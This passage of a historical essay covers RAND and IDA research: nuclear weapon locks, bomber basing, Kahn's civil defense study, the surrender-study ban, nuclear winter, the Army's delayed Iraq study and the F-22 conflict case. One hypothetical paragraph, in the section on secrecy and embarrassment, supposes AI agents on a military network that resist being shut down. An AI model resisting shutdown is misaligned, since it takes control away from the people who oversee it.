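It is hard to show that the true rate is that low. If explosions happen at random at a constant rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is *e*<sup>−*rT*</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when *rT* is about 3. *T* years without an explosion therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates higher than about 3/*T*. By 1958 the United States had had nuclear weapons for thirteen years without an accidental nuclear explosion, which ruled out rates higher than about one every four years. Showing that the rate was below one in 500 years would take 1,500 years without an explosion. The stockpile was also growing, so the early years were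 a poor guide to the later ones.

Engineers can instead estimate how often each part fails and multiply the probabilities. If two switches each fail once in a thousand accidents, and independently, both fail once in a million accidents. But one fire can destroy both switches, and a person who means to set off the bomb may close both. Failure rates for switches are of very little use in estimating the risk of deliberate detonation.

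Locks and sensors are useful even when nobody knows how likely an accidental or unauthorized detonation is. Someone alone with a locked weapon needs a code or a second person's help to set it off, which reduces the risk whether one airman in a thousand is dangerous or one in a million. The advice on refueling bases rested on similar reasoning, since it also held up across a wide range of guesses about the enemy. But a lock might also stop a crew from firing when the president had ordered it to, and officers who feared a surprise attack had good reason to worry about that.

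RAND's *The Aftermath of a Single Nuclear Detonation by Accident or Sabotage* covers the political and military consequences of one weapon exploding, and considers the possibility that an enemy might cause the explosion and make it look like an American accident. A government that misread the event could start a war in response.

The armed forces later put locks on nuclear weapons, but the extent of Iklé's influence on this is disputed. The archive that hosts his memorandum calls it a key document in the history of nuclear safety, but places it within a broader discussion already under way. The Sandia report came out a year earlier, and an Army office had compared nuclear accidents with other disasters before that. But an engineer who calculates an acceptable accident rate may not have thought about a disturbed airman. Iklé probably deserves credit for pressing that problem and linking it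 to a practical remedy, without being the only reason that locks came into use.

Weaver writes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that there has still been no accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation, despite numerous accidents and close calls. Good locks and sensors could explain that record, as could a fair amount of luck.

### How much the broad contract explains

RAND's admirers tend to credit these studies to its freedom to choose and change its questions. Carl Builder, a RAND defense analyst, gives the best-known version of this argument in the RAND anniversary book. In his account, the Air Force expected a list of bases arranged for an effective first strike, but the team delivered a plan for surviving a Soviet one. Builder thinks Air Force planners had quietly assumed they would get enough warning to launch first.

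But Builder joined RAND in about 1969, long after these events. RAND's 1956 account is rather different, describing the project as a study of how the strike force would perform under atomic attack, begun in 1951 "to answer questions posed by the Air Staff". If that is right, the Air Force had asked about survival from the start and there was less to reframe. RAND was writing for the Air Force, though, and had an obvious reason to present its conclusions as something the Air Force had wanted.

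The working papers from 1952 fit Builder's version somewhat better. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952), in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, asked whether it mattered that a force overseas might fly more than two and a half times as many strikes as the same force at home. RAND's *A Little Answer and Some Big Questions for the Target Systems Analysis* (1952) listed planned bases and suggested that some of the vulnerable ones might be removed. The analysts seem to have begun by asking where to put bases and then come to see survival as the larger problem.

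Other RAND researchers also saw that air bases were vulnerable. In June 1952 RAND's cost analysts published *The Cost of Decreasing Vulnerability of Air Bases by Dispersal*, on what it would cost to spread out a wing of B-36 bombers. Wohlstetter's team also drew on RAND's earlier studies of missiles, aircraft and air defense, and a separate RAND group confirmed its findings about bases in the United States. The broad contract probably mattered most here. A firm hired to choose sites would have had no such research to draw on, and little chance of spending five years on the question.

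The contract explains much less about why the Air Force acted on RAND's advice. Commanders do not want to lose their bombers on the ground, and Vandenberg had asked for the study to go faster. The Air Force had its own analysts working on air defense and on warning of a sneak attack. RAND's remedy let the Air Force keep its bombers, mission and budget. In 1956 RAND said it had nothing to contribute on whether the country needed more or fewer B-52s. Officers who liked the existing plan did not welcome the advice, but the Air Force as a whole had a good deal to gain from it. A finding that the country needed far fewer bombers would have been a much harder test of whether the Air Force would act on unwelcome advice.

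Secrecy let the team see real war plans and intelligence, and it let the Air Force hear about its weaknesses without reading about them in the newspapers. But it also kept outsiders from checking the estimates of Soviet strength on which the results depended. Readers could not quote or reproduce the 1956 report without permission. Wohlstetter published an unclassified version of the argument in November 1958. He later defended it in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, where he called the bases "indispensable" in answer to a general who thought he undervalued them. The Reagan Library released Iklé's memorandum at least thirty years after he wrote it, with passages removed.

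Builder writes in the RAND book that people with new ideas often had to get past skeptical colleagues and nervous managers before they could argue with the Air Force. He thinks RAND's reputation for innovation probably owes more to those who had the fortitude to do this than to its research environment. Digby, who was at RAND in the 1950s, emphasizes the many detailed technical studies that made its recommendations credible. The two views are compatible, since it is easier to persist with an idea for five years when someone is paying for the engineering work.

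The contract gave the basing team time and material, but the Air Force's own interest explains most of what it adopted. Iklé's study is a better test of the contract's influence, because a lock on nuclear weapons protected the public but somewhat reduced readiness. The study's value as evidence depends largely on whether an officer requested it or Iklé chose the subject himself. If he chose it, RAND's early freedom led to work on a catastrophe that the Air Force might never have asked about.

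According to Digby in the RAND book, the reputation of Wohlstetter's studies helped RAND carry out and promote others, notably Herman Kahn's study of civil defense.

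## Civil defense, surrender and nuclear winter in Cold War research

Kahn, a physicist, wanted to know how much of the United States would survive a nuclear war and whether cheap preparations could save more of it. RAND appears to have paid for the study with its own money, perhaps because sheltering civilians was not the Air Force's job.

### What Kahn's team estimated

About twenty people from various fields worked on the study for an average of four months each. RAND issued the report, R-322-RC, in July 1958. Kahn summarized it for Congress in June 1959, while on leave at Princeton. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy published the hearings as *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (1959).

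His written statement describes the study as "privately financed by the Rand Corp.," but some of the money may have originated as Air Force fees. In its online record for *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958), RAND says it used discretionary funds, and its standard wording lists gifts, fees from client work and Pentagon money for independent research as possible sources. RAND could still spend these funds without first finding a military client who wanted the study.

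Kahn expected a nuclear war to be a catastrophe with limits, which he thought depended heavily on what the government did beforehand. Many experts thought such a war would destroy the countries that fought it, and Kahn told the committee that 52 Nobel laureates had signed a statement to that effect, which he considered extreme. His team estimated that with moderate civil defense and reasonable military programs, the country should be able to protect half its population from a surprise attack in the 1960s with high confidence, another quarter with medium confidence and the last quarter with low confidence. The economy could return to about half its prewar level within a year and recover fully in 5 to 15 years. Minimum measures for a war in the early 1960s would cost roughly a billion dollars or less. By the early 1970s they might cost tens of billions and work less reliably.

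To estimate recovery, the team divided the United States into an "A country", the 50 to 100 largest cities, and a "B country", everything else, with well over 100 million people. It calculated that if an attack destroyed all of the A country, the B country could probably rebuild it in about ten years. Kahn then told the committee that "we have no faith in that calculation", since nobody knew how to make it. He said he didn't know whether it was too optimistic or too pessimistic.

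Recovery also depended on what people were willing to eat. Fallout contains strontium 90, a radioactive substance that collects in bone, and Kahn proposed sorting food into four grades, each about ten times as contaminated as the one before. Children and pregnant women would get the cleanest food, and only people over 40 or 50 would eat the most contaminated, because they would probably die of something else before bone cancer appeared. Kahn thought the second grade would cost five or ten cents a quart more than the third. A senior official at the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that built the country's nuclear weapons, told him the difference would be at least $50. Kahn conceded that if people were that unwilling to eat contaminated food, the country would not recover quickly.

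The biggest weakness was that the team had considered each kind of damage separately. Kahn believed the country could cope with the fallout, rebuild the cities, or carry on after losing a third of its people. He admitted that the team had never examined what would happen if all this damage came at once, as it would in a war. He guessed that the combined effects would not be crucial in an attack of the size the committee was considering, but was certain they would be very important in a larger one.

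In 1959, Kahn asked for $500 million in additional spending on civil defense. He had first proposed a program of about that size in *Some Specific Suggestions for Achieving Early Non-Military Defense Capabilities and Initiating Long-Range Programs* (Kahn, 1958). More than half the money would buy things that were useful at once, such as improvised fallout protection and evacuation plans, and less than $200 million would go to research and planning. He thought that some cheap measures might save 20 to 50 million lives. The Hoover Institution has since credited him with showing that civil defense cuts casualties "by orders of magnitude", a much larger effect than he claimed for the cheap measures.

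Kahn also thought that civil defense would make American threats more believable. If the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe, the United States might have to strike first and then withstand retaliation from the surviving Soviet forces. Soviet leaders would take that threat seriously only if they thought Americans expected to survive. But a government that expects to survive a war may also be more willing to start one. Kahn recognized that a Soviet Union able to evacuate its cities in a day would likewise have an enormous advantage in negotiations with a country that could not.

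### *On Thermonuclear War* and its critics

Kahn turned the study and his later work at Princeton into three lectures, about seven hours long in total, and then into *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). The book sold 30,000 copies in hardcover, according to WordDisk's article on it, unusually many for a long technical book about strategy.

Critics accused Kahn and his colleagues at RAND of making nuclear war seem manageable. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who himself worked on game theory, argued in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) that such strategic reasoning leaves no room for conscience. An analyst who spends his days comparing 20 million deaths with 40 million may stop asking whether anyone should be preparing to cause them. Philip Green, a political scientist, was more concerned with the analysts' claim to be scientific. In *Deadly Logic* (1966), he argued that they presented political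 and moral choices as technical findings, and that their numbers made guesses look authoritative.

Kahn replied that refusing to think about nuclear war was worse, and he developed the point in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962). He had already made much of the argument at the 1959 hearing, where he said that sooner or later a president might face an opponent who, like Hitler at Munich, was not bluffing. The president would then need to know how destructive a war would be, and advisers who had avoided the subject might panic. Kahn said, for example, that without data from years of weapons tests, a cautious scientist could have overestimated the strontium problem a hundredfold, and officials might have thought they had to abandon American agriculture.

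This is a strong answer to anyone who thought Kahn should have left the subject alone, but a much weaker one to Green, who objected to how the analysts reached their conclusions. Kahn described his dollar figures as "quantitative expressions of intuitive judgments", which is rather close to Green's complaint. But he volunteered most of these weaknesses in his testimony to Congress.

Kahn told the committee that he would have liked to limit the early debate to about 10,000 people, so that experts could settle their technical arguments before the headlines appeared. He accepted that this was not fully possible, or even desirable, in a democracy. The book then brought the argument to a much larger audience.

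Kahn left RAND in 1961 and helped found the Hudson Institute. The usual explanation is that he clashed with RAND's management, which disliked the publicity, and wanted to run his own organization. That does not show that the Air Force pushed him out. At Hudson he still depended on government contracts. The Army's Office of Civil Defense paid for *Changing Prospects, Missions and Roles for Civil Defense* (Brown, Gastil and colleagues, 1965), which Kahn co-wrote, and reviewed it before publication.

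### The Senate bars studies of surrender

In August 1958, a month after RAND issued Kahn's report, the Senate spent a full day debating whether the Pentagon was paying people to plan an American surrender, a question Time magazine called "the year's silliest issue".

The argument over surrender research began with a story in the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* and soon centered on *Strategic Surrender* (1958), by the RAND sociologist Paul Kecskemeti. He had examined how France, Italy, Germany and Japan surrendered in the Second World War and criticized the Allied demand for unconditional surrender. The newspaper was right that public money had supported the work. According to American Diplomacy's *The Better Dead Than Red Amendment* (2004), the project began under President Truman, and Kecskemeti took until 1958 to finish because he worked on it part-time.

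Senator Richard Russell of Georgia proposed an amendment to ban federal spending on studies of when or how the United States should surrender. Under it, officials who proposed or commissioned such a study could also lose their salaries. The Senate passed the amendment 88 to 2, and it became law later that month as part of a spending act.

RAND protested that "nowhere does the study or the book deal with any hypothetical US surrender", in a statement quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Strategic Surrender*. The magazine's reviewer agreed that the book did not discuss a US surrender, and suggested that a sensible planner might want to study one, just as American planners had once prepared for a British attack from Canada.

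American Diplomacy treats the amendment as a response to a problem that hardly existed. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *More About Strategic Surrender* describes a separate study of survival and surrender by another, initially unnamed, agency. People had confused this study with Kecskemeti's because of his title. A senator quoted Defense Secretary Neil McElroy and his deputy as saying that "the studies were only theoretical", which does not deny that they existed. The senators probably picked the wrong book, but they may have been right that someone was studying surrender.

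The ban mattered because it is hard to plan for the end of a nuclear war without considering what a losing government should do. If the next strike could destroy any city, the terms on which a government would stop fighting could decide whether most of its people live. The law did not cover private money, so RAND could still have studied surrender with its own funds. But officials whose salaries were at risk had good reason to avoid the whole subject, and RAND needed those officials for its other work.

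Ten months later, Kahn told Congress how such wars might end. One side would probably get well ahead and tell the other to surrender or negotiate, and the losing side would bargain with whatever weapons it had left. He usually referred to "the side which is behind" without naming a country. He may have been careful because of the law, though he also liked to talk in the abstract. The legal restriction came entirely from Congress, and the Air Force did not stop Kecskemeti's book.

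### The Air Force and the Secretary of Defense

RAND's next serious conflict was with the Air Force. When Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in 1961, he brought in several RAND analysts, including Charles Hitch, Alain Enthoven and Henry Rowen. They examined the services' requests using systems analysis, which compares whole programs by what they cost and achieve. Time's *Defense Top Hand at Rand* gives the example of judging a request for aircraft by its cost to taxpayers, the labor skills involved and the aluminum available. McNamara cut back the B-70 bomber, which the Air Force badly wanted. The Air Force also tried to restrain the studies RAND was doing for McNamara's office.

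The Air Force had some reason to object to RAND advising the Secretary of Defense. It had let RAND see its war plans and weaknesses, and officers would be less candid if their superiors might use what they said to cut the Air Force's budget. But the Air Force answers to the Secretary. If RAND had needed Air Force permission to advise him, it could have criticized the service only as much as the service allowed.

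Frank Stanton, the president of CBS, chaired RAND's board for much of the 1960s. In an oral history published by Columbia University (2006), he recalled quarreling with the Air Force over its contract with RAND. But he also said that RAND could not get its work considered or put into practice without access to the Air Force's leaders.

RAND responded partly by looking for other clients. On July 14, 1966, its board decided to end the exclusive focus on military work and move into social welfare research, according to a Grantome summary of the historian David Jardini's project. Public and private institutions soon provided money, and RAND began working on problems such as housing, health care and civil justice. In his interview, Stanton guessed that the balance was by then "probably fifty-fifty".

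Having more clients made RAND less dependent on any one of them. The Air Force, for example, would have had less power to punish RAND for a study of nuclear catastrophe, though RAND would still have needed someone to fund the study. More clients did not necessarily give researchers more freedom to choose their subjects, because each client, such as a housing agency, wanted research on its own concerns.

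### Why military planners left out fire

The government had known for years that a nuclear attack would start enormous fires. Frank Shelton, the technical director of the Pentagon's Defense Atomic Support Agency, described the danger at the 1959 hearings. The table uses his distances for a ground-level explosion, and the ratios are calculated from the areas.

| Size of bomb | Brick apartment houses collapse | Light kindling catches fire | Fire area compared with blast area |
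|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megaton | Within 3 miles | Within 9 miles | About 9 times as large |
| 10 megatons | Within 7 miles | Within 25 miles | About 13 times as large |

The planners who chose targets for American nuclear weapons counted blast damage but generally left out fire damage. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives the conventional explanation that cautious planners count what they can control or predict, while fire depends on things like the weather and how houses are built.

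A 1953 test in Nevada shows why they thought so. Engineers exposed three miniature wooden houses to the same heat from a nuclear explosion. A shabby house in a yard full of trash burned to the ground. Another, with decayed siding but a clean yard, burst into flame after 15 minutes. The third, which had good paint and a clean yard, was only scorched. Fire damage thus depended on details such as the state of the yards, which a planner in Omaha could hardly know for a Soviet city.

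In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the sociologist Lynn Eden argued that this explanation had cause and effect partly the wrong way round. Before and during the Second World War, American air doctrine emphasized precise bombing of particular factories and other targets. The Air Force therefore hired people who understood how structures collapse, paid for blast tests, and built its damage tables around the results. It did much less of this for fire. Officials were right when they said decades later that blast was easier to predict, but this was partly because much more effort had gone into learning to predict it.

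Eden's account does not require that anyone concealed the danger or wanted an excuse to buy more bombs. Still, leaving out fire tended to increase demand for bombs, because a planner who underestimates what each weapon will destroy will ask for more of them. The best objection to her account is that fire may simply be harder to predict, as the Nevada houses suggest. But three small houses are a poor guide to a burning city, where the fire can create its own winds and some of the thousands of buildings will certainly have trash outside. By the 1980s physicists working for the Pentagon had methods for predicting such fires, which suggests that earlier researchers could have made more progress if someone had funded the work.

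### From dust in 1966 to smoke in 1983

Officials paid for research on how a nuclear war would affect the environment. By March 1962 McNamara and Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had been discussing the commission's research program on the subject, according to the National Security Archive (2017). RAND contributed *The effects of nuclear war on the weather and climate* (Batten, 1966). The "TAB" in its report number, RM-4989-TAB, most likely stands for the commission's Technical Analysis Branch, which would make the commission the client rather than the Air Force.

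Batten was mainly concerned with dust thrown up by ground-level explosions. He noted that large fires might alter the land surface and local weather, but thought scientists needed to understand the atmosphere better before they could say how much. Robert Ayres at Kahn's Hudson Institute also produced a three-volume study of environmental effects, dated 1965. Both works appear in the suggested reading in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, so Congress's advisers knew of them in 1979. Neither had led to much public discussion of a worldwide change in climate.

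In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that smoke from burning cities and forests could block a lot of sunlight. In *Nuclear winter*, Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) then calculated the possible combined effects of smoke and dust, using models first developed for volcanic eruptions. In many of the simulated wars of several thousand megatons, the particles circled the earth within one or two weeks. Average daylight could fall to a few percent of normal, and land temperatures to between −15 and −25 degrees Celsius.

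They also found that a much smaller war might be enough to cause a nuclear winter. A 100-megaton attack on city centers could produce smoke with an average optical depth greater than 2. Optical depth measures how much light a layer removes from a direct beam. At a depth of *τ*, a fraction *e*<sup>−*τ*</sup> gets through, so a depth of 2 lets through about 14 percent. Whether cities burned mattered more than the number of megatons, since a fairly small bomb can start a very large fire.

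The main difference from 1966 was the smoke. Batten did not have the later models, so it would be unfair to blame the contract entirely for his conclusions. The commission seems to have been willing to ask about the climate, and RAND published the answer. But the military's neglect of fire may have slowed research on smoke, because estimating how much smoke a war will produce requires first estimating how much will burn.

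Federal money supported at least part of the 1983 work too. Toon, Ackerman and Pollack worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Turco worked at R&D Associates, a defense contractor founded by former RAND scientists. Sagan was at Cornell. Private money mattered more for publicity. The Henry P. Kendall Foundation and other donors supported a campaign that included a large public conference in Washington at the end of October 1983, nearly two months before the paper appeared in *Science*.

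The order of events angered some critics, and Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) compared it to an attempt at stock-market manipulation. The critics had a point, because most readers heard the alarming conclusion before they could examine the calculations. But Sagan and his colleagues had presented their results to other scientists at a closed meeting that April, so experts could challenge the results before the publicity began.

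The RAND Corporation paper *Nuclear winter* called it regrettable that the issue had become political, and predicted that further research would confirm parts of the original work and contradict others. Later studies did both. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more detailed model of the atmosphere and found much milder cooling. From 2007, Alan Robock and colleagues used newer climate models and again found that a large nuclear war could cause severe cooling for years. The amount of smoke is still one of the largest uncertainties.

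The publicity got the government's attention. In March 1985, Secretary of Defense Weinberger reported to Congress on the uncertainties and on a research program shared by several federal agencies in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger 1985). He concluded that nuclear winter strengthened the case for the administration's existing policies, including new nuclear weapons and the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defense plan.

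## The Army's delay of RAND's Iraq study and the rules on publication

The Air Force allowed Kecskemeti's book on surrender to be published, but members of Congress objected to it. Half a century later, the Army held back a RAND study of the planning for postwar Iraq, and a congressional committee asked to see it. Under the Army's own regulation, officers were not supposed to block a report for being critical, so the case is a good test of how well such a rule protects critical research.

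### From the invasion to the leak

Soon after the invasion of March 2003, the Army asked the Arroyo Center, its federally funded research and development center at RAND, for an authoritative account of how the United States had planned and fought the war. Two of the Army's deputy chiefs of staff sponsored the research. Nora Bensahel and six co-authors studied the occupation and the planning for it. They worked for 18 months and interviewed more than 50 officials, according to the National Catholic Reporter's *Scathing critique unburied* (2008).

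RAND eventually published the work of Bensahel, Oliker and colleagues as *After Saddam* (2008). The preface dates the final draft to October 2004, while press accounts date the study to 2005. The study had classified and unclassified versions, and 2005 may be when the Army received the unclassified one.

The public first heard of the study on February 11, 2008, when the New York Times, which had obtained a draft, reported that the Army had withheld it. Three weeks later Henry Waxman, who chaired the main oversight committee in the House, wrote to the Secretary of the Army to ask for both versions by March 27 and for someone from the Army or RAND to brief his committee (Waxman 2008).

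The study found that several agencies had planned for the occupation and foreseen many of its problems, but few of their ideas reached the war plan. Senior civilians assumed that the fighting would end decisively, that Iraqis would welcome the troops, and that the ministries and police would keep working. They intended to cut the force to between 30,000 and 40,000 by the fall of 2003. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, thought civilians should deal with the aftermath. When the looting began, American troops had no orders to establish law and order, and perhaps not enough soldiers to do it.

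After an exercise in December 2002 showed that the war plans had little detail on the postwar period, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs ordered a new planning group, Task Force IV. It started late, and the main planners outranked its one-star director. The military disbanded it by the end of March 2003, before the postwar period began.

### The Army's reasons

The Times got two explanations for the delay, both included in the Las Vegas Sun's *reconstruction disaster* (2008). A civilian Army official said RAND had taken "a broader perspective" than the Army wanted or had commissioned. Another Pentagon official said Army leaders did not want to risk more friction with Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense. A RAND spokesman told the Times that RAND favored publication as a general policy, but he would not discuss unpublished work.

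The official explanation, that the study was too broad, is partly reasonable but a weak reason to keep an unclassified report from the public. The Army wanted lessons for its own plans and doctrine, and much of the study was about the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon's civilian leaders. But the Army had asked for an account of the planning, and those people had made many of the decisions. A client who thinks a study is too broad can complain to the researchers or decline to pay for another.

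Fear of Rumsfeld explains the Army's delay in 2005 better than its delay in 2007, because he left office in December 2006. The study stayed unpublished for another eighteen months, perhaps because by then no one in the Army saw any advantage in reopening the matter.

The argument also became public despite the delay. In *Mission Not Accomplished*, an article in the Journal of Strategic Studies, Bensahel (2006) blamed overly optimistic assumptions, a dysfunctional interagency process and a lack of contingency plans. The journal's readers could therefore have learned the main conclusions two years before the book came out. Still, a 21-page article for specialists is a poor substitute for a book of about 250 pages that the Army had paid for.

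RAND put the book on its website on June 30, 2008, 44 months after the final draft and less than five months after the Times story. The Center for Public Integrity's *military failure to secure iraq after invasion* credits press reports and pressure from Congress with bringing the study to light. The timing supports this, but the Army had evidently also become more tolerant of criticism of the postwar planning. Its own history of the period, *On Point II*, came out at about the same time, and ricegovinfo's *Two Iraq Reports Now Available* (2008) announced the two together. The Army historians also criticized the weak planning and the optimism behind it, according to History News Network's *New Public Military History Criticizes Pentagon on Post-Invasion Planning for Iraq*.

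### What changed between draft and book

The title changed from "Rebuilding Iraq" to *After Saddam*. The best available way to compare the texts is to set the phrases newspapers quoted from the draft beside the wording RAND published. The table takes the draft phrases from the National Catholic Reporter, and the published wording from the book's summary and Talking Points Memo's *RAND Report Comes Down Hard on Franks, DOD, State Dept*.

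| Subject | Draft, as quoted in February 2008 | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| White House | President Bush and Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, failed to resolve "tensions" between Defense and State | The National Security Council "seems not to have mediated persistent disagreement" between them |
| Defense Department | Lacked "capacity for civilian reconstruction planning and execution" | The same phrase |
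| State Department's Future of Iraq project | "did not constitute an actionable plan" | "not something that could be taken off the shelf" |
| General Franks | Had a "fundamental misunderstanding" of the military's task in securing postwar Iraq | Lacked "a complete view of what his forces were about to undertake" |

The criticism of the White House and of Franks reads a little more gently in the published summary than in the draft. But summaries are often gentler, and the newspapers quoted too little of the draft to show whether the Army asked for changes or RAND's editors made them. The published book is still critical, and its summary quotes Vice President Cheney's prediction, three days before the war, that Iraqis would greet the Americans as liberators.

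### Who reviews a report before release

The first review takes place at RAND. Four people reviewed earlier drafts of *After Saddam*. Bensahel and colleagues also thank one of them, Joseph Collins, among the people involved in planning or carrying out the reconstruction. A reviewer who was involved can catch mistakes that an outside scholar would miss, but he may also have views about what the study should conclude.

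The U.S. Army's *AR 5-21 RAND Arroyo Center* (2018) gives the Army sponsor 30 calendar days to check a completed report for classified material and factual accuracy. The sponsor may refuse public release only if the report contains classified, proprietary or sensitive information that no one has authorized for release, or factual errors that RAND has not corrected. The regulation explicitly bars refusal because a report criticizes the Army or disagrees with its leaders. This text dates from a 2012 revision, so the 1994 edition was in force during the Iraq case, but the Times reported in 2008 that Army rules already barred officials from withholding critical analyses.

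That rule is generous for a research client, but the regulation does not release the report automatically if the sponsor misses the 30-day deadline, and it gives RAND no appeal. It also does not define "sensitive", so an officer could interpret the term broadly. The deputy chief of staff known as the G-8 can approve exceptions to the regulation, and that office was one of the two sponsors of the Iraq study.

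Contracts tend to presume against release. Under a standard Defense Department clause on disclosure of information, a contractor needs the contracting officer's written approval to release even unclassified information about the work, unless it is already public or comes from fundamental research. The Army's rule sets out when its own officers are to give permission, which is weaker than a right RAND could enforce. RAND would also be unlikely to sue a client it hopes to keep.

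Under the department's instruction on distribution statements, technical documents carry a letter that shows who may have them. Statement A allows public release. B restricts a document to federal agencies, C to agencies and their contractors, D to the Defense Department and its contractors, and E to the department alone. Under F, the office that controls the document decides each further release. These letters are separate from classification, so even an unclassified report can be withheld from the public. *After Saddam* carries the wording of Statement A.

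### Secrecy and embarrassment

RAND's Iraq project produced eight volumes, and the public can read two of them. The six restricted volumes include ones on combat, command and control, and moving and supplying the force. An army at war has obvious reasons not to publish the details of how it commands its troops. The restricted volume on the occupation has the same seven authors as *After Saddam* and covers the same subject, so RAND could evidently keep the protected material in one volume and publish the rest in another.

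Withholding an unclassified version like that is much harder to justify on security grounds. The order on classified information in force in 2005 and President Obama's 2009 order both prohibited officials from classifying anything to prevent embarrassment. But an official who fails to answer a request to publish has not classified anything, so the prohibition does not apply.

Other research on Iraq also met obstacles to publication. In March 2008 the Pentagon declined to post an Institute for Defense Analyses study of captured Iraqi documents online and offered to mail copies instead, according to Free Government Information. The Federation of American Scientists posted all five volumes, with the government's redactions. A critical 2006 study prepared for the Pentagon was released only in part, after a Freedom of Information Act request, according to the Federation of American Scientists'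 *Pentagon Study Critiques 2003 Transition in Iraq*. General Ricardo Sanchez, who had commanded the troops in Iraq, said that Rumsfeld had the study suppressed.

The Army has also been slow to publish work by its own historians. In *Lawmakers Call on Army to Release Lessons-Learned Report on Iraq War* (2018), two members of Congress accused it of withholding an unclassified history of the war, and one of them, Jackie Speier, said it was unwilling "to publicly air its mistakes". The Army published that history in January 2019. It therefore seems unlikely that the Army delayed RAND's study mainly because RAND was an outside contractor.

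Suppose an FFRDC studied whether AI agents on a military network could resist being shut down, and found that some could. The method the agents used would be a legitimate secret, because an adversary might exploit it. If the study also found that a command had installed the agents without testing the shutdown procedure, that finding would mostly be embarrassing. But the two can be hard to separate, because an enemy who learns that nobody tested the procedure also learns where to look for weaknesses.

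It helps to ask the sponsor what harm publication would do and when that harm would end. If publication would expose an unrepaired weakness, the case for secrecy should end once someone repairs it. A sponsor who can't name the harm, or who keeps postponing the date, is probably protecting something else. Delay also matters more for AI research than it did for the Iraq study. After a 44-month delay, a study of AI systems finished in early 2023 would come out in late 2026, when few people would still be using those systems.

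### What a missing AI report can show

There seems to be no public count of what share of FFRDC work is published. One would be hard to make, because a single project can produce a book, several restricted volumes and a dozen briefings, and even the title of a classified study may be secret. The Iraq project's figure of two volumes out of eight comes from one wartime study, so it is weak evidence about other FFRDC work.

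Without that share, it is hard to know how much to infer from the absence of a report. Suppose an observer puts the probability that a center has studied the loss of control over AI at *q*, and the probability that such a study would be public by now at *p*. If a thorough search finds nothing, the probability that the study exists falls to *q*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *qp*). Starting from even odds, it falls to about 9 percent if centers publish nine in ten such studies, but only to 43 percent if they publish one in four.

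The Arroyo Center's managers can recommend projects themselves, which gives them a more formal role in choosing topics than their Air Force colleagues have. They can also spend up to 25 percent of the center's annual budget on exploratory and supporting analysis. Some work never becomes a report, and an early look at AI risk could be paid for entirely from this part of the budget without producing anything to publish.

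Researchers at a think tank do not need such a release, so they can post a report on AI risk the day after they finish it. But no government reviewer will catch a passage that would help someone misuse an AI system to make a weapon, so the think tank has to rely on its own judgment or find outside readers.

The grantee may also soften a finding before anyone outside sees it, or never propose a study that its donor would dislike. Grantees have an incentive to do this when one grantmaker funds much of the field, but that doesn't show that AI policy groups have done it, and any claim about how often they do is conjecture.

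## The F-22 study at IDA and the rules on conflicts and competition

In 2006 Dennis Blair, the president of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), was also a paid director of a company that made parts for the F-22 fighter. IDA, a nonprofit that ran three federally funded research and development centers, was advising the Pentagon on how to buy the aircraft. IDA had a written policy on conflicts of interest, and Blair had disclosed his directorship every year.

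### Blair's directorships and the F-22 studies

Blair retired from the Navy in May 2002 after commanding American forces in the Pacific. That October he became a senior fellow at IDA and joined the board of EDO, which made the F-22's missile launchers. By the time he became IDA's president in November 2003, he was also a director of Tyco International, which made small electronic components for the aircraft. He gave up a post on an advisory committee at Raytheon, a larger defense company, because it overlapped too much with IDA's work. He discussed EDO with the trustees who were choosing the president, and they agreed he would stay out of any study that concerned the company.

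IDA then did two studies of the F-22. The first, an independent cost estimate that Congress had called for, ran from September 2004 to August 2005. Blair sat on its senior review group. He decided without consulting anyone that he could, because the study was fairly mechanical, EDO supplied only one subsystem, and he thought IDA's president should look after the quality of work for Congress. The second study compared buying 60 aircraft under one three-year contract with buying them a year at a time. Blair signed its task order and received progress reports.

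The Air Force needed the second study because the law allows a multiyear contract only if, among other conditions, it will bring substantial savings. IDA delivered its report on May 15, 2006, and the Air Force sent Congress its justification the next day. It later put the savings at about $225 million.

In late July the Washington Post reported Blair's ties to EDO, and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, published its own investigation. POGO's *The "I" Doesn't Stand for "Independent"* counts 31,787 shares and stock options. Senator John Warner, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, called the situation "extremely, extremely disturbing" at a hearing, according to Government Executive's *Senator concerned contracting report may have been tainted* (2006). Blair had told the Post that IDA had no conflict-of-interest policy for its officers and that he had been heavily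 involved in the second study, though he later said he had confused it with the first. He left EDO's board on July 31, gave his shares to charity, gave up his options, and resigned from IDA effective September 11.

### What the inspector general found

Warner and two other senators asked for an independent review. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Alleged Conflict of Interest* (November 30, 2006) concluded that Blair had broken IDA's rules for employees and should have disqualified himself from all F-22 work that could affect EDO or Tyco. It found that his seat on the first study's review group was an actual conflict. His role in the second study was too small to be one, but the report concluded that he should still have withdrawn at the start because a president can influence any study.

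The inspector general also concluded that the breach had no effect on either study. The evidence was mainly sworn testimony from Blair and six analysts who had worked on both. The analysts agreed that he gave no guidance on the second study, and said that its savings figures matched their own working papers. They had worked for Blair, so they were not ideal witnesses, but the conclusion is probably right. EDO's launchers made up less than half of 1 percent of the cost of the F-22 program, and its 2005 launcher contract came to less than 3 percent of its sales. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Stepping Down Anyway*, an IDA researcher also told the hearing that the study had found the Air Force's savings estimate too high, a finding that a president trying to help the program would be unlikely to want.

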